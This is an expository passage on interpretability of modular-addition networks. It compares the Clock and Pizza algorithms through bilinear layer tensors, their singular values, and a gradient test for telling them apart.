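An imitation of several layers can differ from the original in more ways than an imitation of one layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with known logic, transcoders that span several layers can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step circuits and still match the model's behaviour. In a bilinear network, one would look for such a change in the separate layer tensors, because the tensor of the whole network would change only if the function had changed too.

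### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the best-known case of networks solving one task in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods that both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock, the circle method described earlier, multiplies waves to add the angles of a and b. For one frequency, its logits are cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or which thin slice of the pizza, the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. Midpoints near the centre are hard to classify, and this makes the logits smaller for numbers on nearly opposite sides:

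|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention weights in one of them, which makes it equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network. After they isolated a single circle in this model, the Pizza formula, whose logits vary with a − b, explained about 99% of the variance in the model's logits. The Clock formula explained about 75%. The logits of a model with normal attention did not vary with a − b in this way, so the method a model learned depended on whether its attention weights were fixed.

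When a bilinear layer receives a and b as separate one-hot vectors, every entry of T is a logit, so the difference does appear in the tensor. For p = 5 and one frequency, the formulas give:

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sums | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Logit of the correct answer | 1 | 1, 0.809 or 0.309, depending on a − b |
| Singular values of the output unfolding | 5.590, twice | 3.953, twice |
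| Singular values of each input unfolding | 5.590, twice | 3.620, twice; 1.581; 1.126, twice |

The cosine between the two tensors is 0.915. Their output unfoldings have the same left singular vectors, the waves cos ωc and sin ωc, so looking only at the output directions would show the same circle in both. The input unfoldings differ clearly because the absolute value adds waves of other frequencies.

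However, T shows a difference in logits here, not the steps that produced the logits. A bilinear layer with enough hidden units can have any table of logits as its tensor, including the Pizza algorithm's, without computing an absolute value.

The way the inputs enter the layer matters as well. Take the Clock's tensor, T(c, j, k) = cos(ω(j + k − c)), and add the two one-hot vectors together before the layer, as He and colleagues did in their network. The logit for c is then

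cos(ω(2a − c)) + cos(ω(2b − c)) + 2 cos(ω(a + b − c)) = 4 cos²(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The left side looks like the Clock plus two unwanted terms. The right side is the Pizza formula with its first factor squared and the result multiplied by 4. Geometrically, the layer squares the midpoint as a complex number, which doubles its angle.

Zhong and colleagues also proposed a gradient test, which rules out the Clock if a logit has the same gradient with respect to the embeddings of a and b. These gradients are always equal in this layer because it receives only the sum of the two inputs. The test therefore rules out the Clock for this network, even though the network's tensor is exactly the Clock's.
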